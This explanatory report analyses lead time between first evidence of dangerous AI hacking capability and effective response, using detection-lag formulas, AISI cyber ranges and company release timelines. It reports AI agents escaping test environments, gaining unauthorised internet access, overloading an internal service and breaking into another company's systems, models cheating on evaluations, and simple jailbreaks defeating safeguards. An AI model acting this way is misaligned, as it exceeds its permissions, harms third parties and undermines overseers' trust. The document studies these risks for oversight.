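# Lead time between first evidence of a dangerous AI capability and an effective response

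## What lead time is and how it is measured

The lead time on a dangerous AI capability is the time that companies, governments and defenders have between the first evidence of that capability and the point at which it can cause serious harm. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at breaking into software, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with nearly the same hacking ability. Defenders who learned of the danger on the day of the announcement had a little under five months.

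Whether five months is a long time depends on what had to happen in that period. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that defending the world's computer infrastructure "might take years", while the abilities of the best models would probably advance a great deal within months.

### The terms

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause large-scale harm if somebody misused it or the model used it without permission. Examples include breaking into well-defended computers and helping to make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes look for such abilities with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A careless test can miss a great deal, so testers also use elicitation, which means giving the model tools, better prompts, extra training or more computing time to bring out its full ability. Even then,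 the result shows only the least that the model can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats an evaluation as an estimate of this lower bound, which is the highest level of danger that any test has detected in the model. Several AI companies have also set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have said in advance that they will act.

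Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use and vetting users. How many remain in place depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that training produces), run them on a private machine and alter them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights, including monitoring, control over access and the ability to recall the model. The downloaded copy keeps its refusal training, but people who hold the weights can often remove it with further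 training.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the company behind GLM-5.3, so its findings alone might not be conclusive. But AISI had similar results with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

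### When the clock starts and stops

Measuring lead time requires three dates, each less precise than it sounds: when a model first has the capability, when the first evidence of it appears, and when someone could use it to do serious harm because no effective safeguards prevent it.

The date when a capability first existed can be ambiguous. *GLM-5.3*, the developer Z.ai's description of its model, reports that the model shares its base with GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the first and usually most expensive stage. Those gains raised its score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real software flaws, from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai remarks that the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The capability could be dated to June, when a model on the same base was already available, or to August, when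 the ability had been trained into it. August is the more practical answer, but June is the right one if the extra training is cheap enough for a serious attacker to do alone.

First evidence is the earliest test result, observation or incident that should make an informed person suspect the capability, and people become informed at different times. For the public, lead time began on 7 April. It began earlier for many of Anthropic's partners, who had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks.

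The last date marks when harm becomes possible, which may be well before harm happens. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence that attackers need more than a capable model, but weaker evidence that no attacks took place, since developers receive no logs from copies run on private machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for watching what models can do rather than how widely people use them, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, whether or not anybody sells it. It also concedes that real-world obstacles help determine whether a new ability favours attackers. A window that closes when harm becomes possible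 is therefore a cautious measure and may be too short by however long attackers take to get organised.

### The formulas

Given the dates, four quantities follow.

- Detection lag: D = date of first evidence − date on which the capability exists
- Warning window: W = date on which harm becomes possible − date of first evidence
- Response time: R = time to verify + time to decide + time to implement
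- Margin: M = W − R

If the margin is positive, the response arrives in time. If it is negative, the response comes too late.

If T months pass between the capability's existence and possible harm, and the detection lag is D months, the window is W = T − D. Each month of detection lag therefore shortens the window by one month. If D is larger than T, the window is negative, and the first evidence may well be the harm itself. With luck, that harm is a warning shot, an event that shows the danger clearly but causes only limited damage.

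Bova and colleagues give the detection lag a mathematical form. They place danger on a single scale and assign the available tests a sensitivity r(u) at each level u. If the model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the probability that the tests have registered the crossing is

P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the sensitivity r is a constant k, the probability of detection becomes 1 − exp(−k(y − y*)). The tests will probably miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold, and they become more likely to detect it as it moves further past. Suppose that ability grows by one unit a month and k is 1. The tests then have a 63% chance of detecting the crossing within one month and an 86% chance within two, and the average lag is one month. If nobody has built a test for some stretch of the scale, r is zero there, and the lag grows by the time the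 model takes to cross that stretch.

The stages of the response often fall to different people. After Anthropic's announcement, the British institute AISI did some of the verifying, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Deciding means choosing what to do about a confirmed danger, such as restricting or delaying a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that by August 2026 some American developers were slowing the release of new models over security risks.

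Implementation can be the slowest stage. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) puts the time organisations take to install a released software fix at a few days to several months, though a configuration change or a network control can protect a system in the meantime. The response time, R, ends only with an effective response, meaning a measure that is in place, not just announced, and substantially reduces the harm.

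### A worked example

Suppose a developer's model gains a dangerous capability, and a rival that uses no safeguards catches up six months later. The developer's tests detect the capability after one month, which leaves W = 6 − 1 = 5 months to respond. Verifying the finding takes half a month, deciding what to do takes one and a half, and implementing the response takes four, so R = 6 months. Then M = W − R = −1, which means the response is in place one month after the rival catches up.

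Adding up the stages assumes that each one starts only when the previous one ends. When some of the work can overlap, R is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose implementation consists of 2.5 months of building and 1.5 months of rollout. Building can start on the day of the first evidence, but rollout can't start until the product is finished and the decision has been made. One chain (verify, decide, roll out) takes 3.5 months and the other (build, roll out) takes 4. R is therefore 4 months and the margin is +1, even though each step takes as long as before. A quicker decision would no longer shorten R, because deciding is not on the longest chain.

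Real durations are uncertain. If W and R in the version without overlap are independent normal variables, with means of 5 and 6 months and a standard deviation of 2 months each, their difference M is also normal, with mean −1 and standard deviation √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83. The chance that M is above zero is the area of a standard normal curve beyond 1/2.83 ≈ 0.354, or about 36%. So a plan that is a month late on average still works more than a third of the time. A plan that is exactly on time on average fails half the time, and for a 90% chance of success the average window has to exceed the average response by 3.6 months. Independence is a simplifying assumption, and dropping it changes the result little. The chance is 31% if the correlation between W and R is 0.5, and 39% if it is −0.5.

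Lead time concerns a single capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead compares the interval between consequential changes in deployed capabilities with the time needed to assess and respond to each change. When the interval is shorter, new changes arrive before the response to the last one is ready. According to the paper, this mismatch does not establish that safeguards are inadequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back until further controls are available. The mismatch also does not make the margin for any particular change negative. If changes come every 3 months, each with a window of 8 months, and a response takes 6 months, every response is ready 2 months before its window closes. But two responses will be under way at any time, and an organisation with staff for only one will fall steadily behind.

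### Responses that are partly in place

Many real measures, such as software repair, spread gradually, whereas the discussion so far has treated a response as either finished or not. Suppose the share of systems protected t months after work begins is 1 − exp(−t/3). If work begins at the first evidence, about 81% of systems are protected when the five-month window closes. If verifying and deciding take two months first, repairs have only three months and the share is 63%.

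On such a curve, the response time depends on what share of systems must be protected for the response to count as "effective". Half of the systems are protected after 2.1 months, 90% after 6.9 and 99% after 13.8. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether the response was in time if they choose different thresholds.

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that a response must be operational within 6 to 12 months to count as a response at all, and concludes that African countries should borrow existing defensive capability through partnerships instead of building their own. That seems right as a statement of priorities, but the all-or-nothing test is too strict. A two-year programme that protects a third of a country's hospitals in its first six months has done some good within the window. The share of systems protected can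 overstate the share of harm avoided, though, because attackers look for machines that haven't been repaired.

### The price of false alarms

If every delay eats into the margin, why not act on the first sign? Because first signs are sometimes wrong, and acting has a cost: money, delayed products, and the patience of people whom the next alarm will have to convince. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting avoids if the danger is real. Acting pays when pL is greater than C, or

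p > C / L.

Rough figures show how low this threshold can be. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its defensive programme, and estimated that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. If a programme at that price avoided 1% of one year's losses, or $5 billion, it would be worth its cost at any probability above 2%. L covers only the loss that the action avoids, so a response that will probably arrive late has a smaller L and needs stronger evidence to justify it.

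*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous surprise would be substantially worse than building test facilities too early. This assumes that C/L is small, which is easy to accept for test facilities but less obvious for a costly step such as keeping a valuable model off the market for a year.

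The rule also leaves out a third option, waiting for verification. Suppose that verification takes two weeks, is conclusive, and allows $200 million of avoidable loss if the danger is real. Waiting saves the $100 million if the alarm is false. Acting at once is then better only if p × 200 exceeds (1 − p) × 100, or when the probability is above one third. Between 2% and 33%, it is best to check first. The upper figure is lower if losses mount faster during the check.

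### Three windows on different clocks

The worked example assumed that the danger comes from a rival who catches up. In that case, the lead time is the misuse window, which closes when people who would abuse a capability can get it without effective safeguards. It is usually measured by the open-weight lag, which is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in time on a given ability. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders and put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The window would close sooner if someone stole a closed model's weights or found a reliable way around its safeguards.

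A developer's own model can also do harm before anyone outside the company has it. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers had recently revealed cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and hacking into outside systems. The open-weight lag is irrelevant in such cases. The relevant time runs from when the capability exists to when the model can first reach something it could damage, which may be only hours. The test that supplies the first evidence can itself be the incident. W is then zero, and any response that begins with that evidence comes too late, so protection has to be in place before the test starts.

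The third clock applies to AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research need not injure anyone directly, but it leaves less time to respond to later dangerous capabilities. If the rival in the example catches up in three months instead of six and detection still takes one, the window shrinks by 60%, from five months to two. Some responses would also speed up, since AI can help with testing and with writing software fixes, but others depend on slow work such as shipbuilding. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the American nuclear deterrent, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The paper argues that if AI appreciably accelerates science and technology, a country that takes this long to modify its defences may be unable to stay ahead of an adversary looking for ways to defeat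 them.

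## How early tests can detect a dangerous capability

The detection lag depends mainly on whether anyone has built a test for the capability, how often people run it, how hard its tasks are, and how well the testers elicit the capability.

If testing happens every six months and a model crosses a threshold at a random moment, the average wait until the next test is three months. Developers usually test a new model before releasing it, which shortens the wait, but the model's ability can grow after those tests as people find better prompts and tools for it.

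Elicitation matters partly because testers usually cap the computing a model may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks models can solve, and how fast the best models appear to improve. A tight cap can therefore hide an ability that an attacker with more computing would find. Testers also can't tell models apart if the tasks are so easy that every recent model succeeds, or so hard that every model fails.

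### A mathematical model of testing

Bova and colleagues assume that a test can overlook an ability but never reports one that is absent. Their estimate ŷ, the highest level of danger that any test has detected, can therefore trail the true level y but never lead it. If the scale starts at zero and the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the detection formula given earlier implies that the average distance between the two is

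y − E[ŷ] = (1 − exp(−ky)) / k,

where E[ŷ] is the average estimate. The distance grows at first and then settles close to 1/k. With k = 2 the estimate ends up half a unit behind the truth, and with k = 0.5 it ends up two units behind. A steady error like this would be fairly harmless if testers knew k, because they could add 1/k to every result. They don't know it. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations from two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from either.

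Their simulations use a scale from 0 to 10, a danger threshold at 5, and ability that grows by one unit per period. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other (values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results). Then they repeat the comparison with less money: evaluators build few good tests above level 6, and the sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The chance that the tests miss the crossing altogether is

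exp(−(k₁ × 1 + k₂ × 4)),

where k₁ is the sensitivity between levels 5 and 6 and k₂ the sensitivity between 6 and 10.

| Sensitivity, levels 5 to 6 | Sensitivity, levels 6 to 10 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | below 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |

Underfunding hurts the weaker tests far more. Their chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to 41%, but their average lag falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27. This is because the average excludes missed crossings, and most of the detections that remain come early. Anyone who judged a testing programme by its average lag would conclude that the cuts had improved it.

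Concentrating tests on the most dangerous levels also works badly. When Bova and colleagues move nearly all the sensitivity above level 6, the average lag grows by about one period, and the estimate is far too low until models reach that level. Governments would see little sign of danger before the threshold and would probably have prepared little. The paper recommends splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more dangerous abilities.

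Commercial pressure can gradually lead to a shortage of tests. In another of the simulations, developers pay for many tests at first, then cut back as they compete to release models sooner. The early tests stay accurate for a while, but the error grows suddenly just past the threshold. A good record before then is therefore weak evidence that testing will work when it is needed.

Bova and colleagues accept that the convenient assumption that tests never raise false alarms often fails in practice. AISI found cheating in all of its own evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the answer by cheating may score above its real ability, so estimates in practice can be too high as well as too low.

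### Dropping the hardest tasks

The hardest tests cost the most to run, so they are tempting to cut when money is short. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) analyzes the effect of cutting them.

Bova measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled human needs for it, and finds that the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubles whenever that time doubles. A proper evaluation covers a window of difficulty, from tasks that the model completes 90% of the time to tasks that it completes 10% of the time. If b and u are the lower and upper ends of the window, counted in doublings, the total cost is

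C = n × d × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d)) / ln 2.

Here n is the number of tasks per doubling of difficulty, and d is the number of doublings of difficulty that it takes to double the cost, which is about 1. If the budget R is smaller than C and the testers drop the hardest tasks first, the upper end falls to

u′ = d × log₂(R × ln 2 / (n × d) + 2^(b/d)).

In a window that runs from one-hour to 64-hour tasks, with d = 1, the midpoint is 8 hours, where the model succeeds half the time. With half the necessary budget, the longest remaining task takes 32.5 hours, and the evaluation keeps 84% of its tasks. With a tenth of the necessary budget, the longest takes 7.3 hours, and the evaluation keeps nearly half of its tasks. That share might look adequate in a published report, but the model would probably succeed on most of the remaining tasks, so the testers would learn little about which tasks are difficult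 for it.

How much this matters depends on how testers analyze the results. Bova simulates models from 2025 to 2030, sets a threshold at tasks that take a human 2²⁰ seconds (about 291 hours), and compares two methods of detecting when models cross it. One fits a curve to the model's success rate at each difficulty and finds the task length at which success falls to 50%. Even with a much reduced budget, this method detects the crossing about when it happens. The other adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, which resembles the usual practice of reporting a percentage score. It works well only with close to a full budget. With a smaller budget, it detects the crossing late, and often not at all.

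A fitted curve can extend beyond the hardest task in the test, whereas a model can't earn points on tasks that the testers have removed. This is a good reason to fit curves, though the simulation probably overstates how well they work. Bova's simulated models follow exactly the type of curve that the method fits, with a fixed slope, while the slopes in the real data vary a good deal. If a real model does well on one kind of long task and badly on another, extrapolating from short tasks could overestimate or underestimate its ability.

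### AISI's simulated networks

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI also counts the steps completed in unsuccessful attempts, and weaker models were already completing a substantial number. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

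Progress continued quickly, and AISI needed harder tests. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also became the first to break into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The hardest of these is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended computer security practices. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) explains that this range has no planted path, so a model has to find a way in that the designers didn't intend.

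Two OpenAI models did so in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11 of 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

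These results come with serious caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the models. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the head start doesn't explain why the models found routes that nobody had planted, or why they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI observed for the first time on its ranges.

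Informed people had reason to suspect the capability before AISI published its result. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI's tests provided much firmer evidence, but the institute published them about two weeks after the model's release.

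### From never solved to always solved

Zero Energy gave AISI little advance notice, since one OpenAI model failed every time and the next succeeded every time. The underlying ability may still have grown smoothly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each one with the same independent probability p. The chance of completing the attack is p³², which is about 3% if p is 90%, 19% if p is 95%, and 72% if p is 99%. A model can therefore be reliable at each step and still fail nearly every attack, until a modest gain in reliability makes it succeed most of the time. Real models can retry and find detours, so the steps aren't independent, but any test that gives credit only for complete success will tend to show similar sudden jumps in results.

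Running a test only a few times also makes a dangerous capability easier to miss. A model that would succeed 20% of the time has about a 7% chance of failing 12 runs in a row. Twelve failures therefore don't quite rule out a 20% success rate, which would already be worrying because an attacker can try again. At a few hundred dollars a run, more attempts are affordable.

Partial scores are a better remedy. The testing company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks at several levels of difficulty, involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" tasks. The tests showed that Sol already had some of the relevant ability, and they can still measure improvement in the next model.

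GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. That could be chance, but it may mean that tasks humans rate as hard aren't always hard for an AI model. If so, it casts doubt on the assumption in Bova and colleagues' model that testers can order all their tests on a single scale. An AI model might pass a test of a severe ability while failing a test of an apparently milder one, so testers who wait for success on the easy tasks before running the hard ones could detect the severe ability late.

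Partial progress is harder to score on a realistic network. The Last Ones has a planned route, so testers could count the steps a model completed. Without a planned route, there is no agreed list of steps, although testers could still record how much of the network a model controls at each point in the test. If they don't, more realistic tests may give less warning.

### Trends and thresholds

A threshold test shows whether a model has reached a given level of capability, while a trend in scores can suggest when a future model will reach it. Trends could therefore in principle provide evidence before the capability exists, making the detection lag negative. Bova and colleagues argue for tracking trends partly because governments need time to set up research and policies, and may see no reason to begin if they concentrate only on a distant threshold. Another of their reasons is that the threshold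 may turn out to be too high, in which case serious harm could occur before a model reaches it.

The record of forecasting in 2026 is mixed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An attack that takes eight times as long as the tasks models can currently complete would be three doublings away, which is 24 months on the first estimate and about 14 on the second.

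A forecast that is ten months too late could do real damage to a plan, but someone who followed the trend would still have known that the capability was coming and roughly how soon, whereas a threshold test would have been negative throughout. A fast trend is also a reason to build tests early. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks that models can handle about doubles in the five months that AISI took to build Zero Energy, so a range that seems very hard when the designers start may be only moderately hard when they finish.

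Forecasts are less reliable for abilities that nobody is tracking closely. Z.ai was surprised by how fast GLM-5.3's hacking ability developed, and other developers may have similar surprises. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer could therefore miss it because it wasn't a goal of the training.

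The choice of benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) matters too. On CyberGym, which measures how well models find flaws in software, *GLM-5.3* reports a score of 84.5, up from 77.2 for the previous model. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, and its predecessor solved 29. Someone who followed only CyberGym would have seen a small improvement while the number of working attacks more than tripled. Scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise, so the trend will flatten even if the danger keeps growing.

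Many people reasonably object that benchmark scores translate poorly into risk. AISI wrote that its earlier cyber ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. A model might improve steadily on such networks and still get caught immediately in a real one. Danger may also increase unevenly with general ability, with long stretches in which better scores make no practical difference followed by a sudden rise.

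But this is a poor reason to prefer thresholds, since testers use the same kinds of tasks to decide whether a model has crossed one. The easier test also gave useful notice in this case, since Mythos Preview succeeded on a weakly defended network seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened one. Neither network had people defending it, so the objection still partly holds. The sensible response to a trend is probably to start preparations that need few resources, such as building better tests, and to ask for more realistic evidence before taking measures that need many.

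### When tests find little danger

The value of a reassuring test result depends on how likely the test was to detect a real danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

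That doubt affects how much the finding should lower a reader's estimate of the risk, because the published conclusion would be the same whether the methods miss a high risk often or rarely. Suppose the chance of a high risk is 10% before the assessment, and the methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If they also return "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the 10% only to 6.6%. If they do so 5% of the time, it reduces the 10% to 0.6%.

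For its fairly brief October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. Anthropic lists several of the same worries among its own report's limitations: its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, and they may notice that they are being tested more often than it thinks. The reasoning that models write out as they work is also becoming less reliable evidence of what they are doing.

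Anthropic has rated at least one risk too low, though the example concerns safeguards rather than misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that should catch dangerous requests. The commentary also reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated, so further progress would barely show in the scores.

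METR examined that part of the report, this time with extensive access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, at least 16 weeks passed before METR published its finding on 5 November.

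## From first test result to release decision inside a company

When a test first suggests that a model is dangerous, the company that trained it may be the only organisation that knows the model exists. At first, that company alone decides how to respond.

The leading companies follow roughly the same sequence. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and runs quick automated tests on them. Staff then start using a promising checkpoint for their own work, often as an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Specialists spend longer trying to bring out its full ability, and outside testers also test it. Engineers build safeguards and try to break them. Finally, managers compare the results with the company's thresholds and approve a release, which may go to selected organisations before everyone else.

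These stages overlap, and staff may use a model well before testing is finished. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). This was six weeks before the public heard of the model.

### How long the stages take

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, which on o3's schedule would have been after the release.

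The intervals below don't all measure the same thing, so the table gives the starting point for each. A dash marks a date that isn't firmly established.

| Model | Starting point | Release | Interval | Time outsiders had before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ends, August 2022 | General, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Up to 6 months |
| o3 | – | General, 16 April 2025 | – | Less than a week for some testers |
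| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use begins, 24 February 2026 | Selected organisations, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Several weeks for many partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI can't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, 6 August 2026 | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026; paying users within days | 28 days | Probably under 4 weeks |

The figure for how long outsiders had with Astra is an inference. On 7 August OpenAI was still promising to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing the model, so most of that testing probably happened later.

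Anthropic took longer to release a model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview for general use. When it announced the first such model, Claude Fable 5, it explained that it had wanted safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse.

Companies were releasing new models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, or roughly one every 16 days. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If each of Google's models needed the 42 days that Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic, two or three would be in the process at any time. Closely related models can share some of the work but not all of it, since a tester who assumes that a new version is much like the old one can be badly wrong, as GLM-5.3 showed.

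Tight schedules especially affect outside testers because developers may still be changing the safeguards just before release. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testing confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Although AISI had access to the model, it couldn't establish whether the version released to the public was safe.

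### What OpenAI paused for Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests showed a large advance in the hacking ability of Astra, a model still in development. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's framework required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

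OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and testing already met the new rules, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work had priority.

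This pause was separate from an earlier one in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI had stopped that training on its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks in late July because its agents had broken into another company's systems. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

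Some of the new safeguards protect against the model's own actions. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, isolated the systems it runs on, and set up automated monitoring of its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. Simple detectors check every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

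To limit misuse, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests, made it more cautious with accounts that seemed risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. In tests with prompts designed to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a big improvement, but refusals alone wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Filters and account monitoring are useful partly because each attempt is another chance to catch the attacker.

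OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and released it two days later to a limited set of organisations. *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days.

The response took four weeks, and OpenAI could have taken longer if misuse through its own service were the only concern. The developer of a closed model can keep the margin positive by delaying release, as long as nobody steals the model and the company is willing to bear the commercial cost. But delaying release doesn't stop a rival from developing the same ability or protect against what the model might do inside the company.

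### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Getting from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer took 26 days, partly because the first strong result wasn't conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious software flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

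The threshold's wording adds to the work of deciding whether a model has crossed it. A model can count as Critical by finding unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and building working attacks on them without human help, so one successful break-in isn't enough evidence. Ruling out this capability is even harder, because a test shows only the least that a model can do.

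OpenAI acted on the weaker standard, so it could build safeguards while verification was still under way. If it had waited until 1 September to start, and the work had taken the same 28 days, Astra would have come out at the end of the month. More importantly, without the early start, Astra would have spent those 26 days under weaker controls inside the company. A false alarm would have delayed some research and used a good deal of computing. Anthropic has been similarly cautious about biology. It kept Fable 5's safeguards on Fable 5.1 while judging, with some uncertainty, that the model was not the more serious kind of threat.

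A weakness of the standard is that whether a company "cannot rule out" a capability depends on its tests as well as its model. A company with poor tests can't rule out much, and one that has already adopted strong safeguards has less reason to find out how dangerous its model is. The phrase also doesn't distinguish a model that is barely over the line from one that is far past it and may need much stronger safeguards. It would be a pity if companies used the phrase instead of measuring, because people outside the company also rely on the results.

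### Two escapes and the pauses that followed

The July break-in had its start on 26 May 2026, when an agent first gained unauthorised internet access during the training of new research models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed such cases before the end of May. On 4 July agents took down an internal service by overloading it. The security team closed one route, rebuilt the service and allowed hacking evaluations to resume, but the leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

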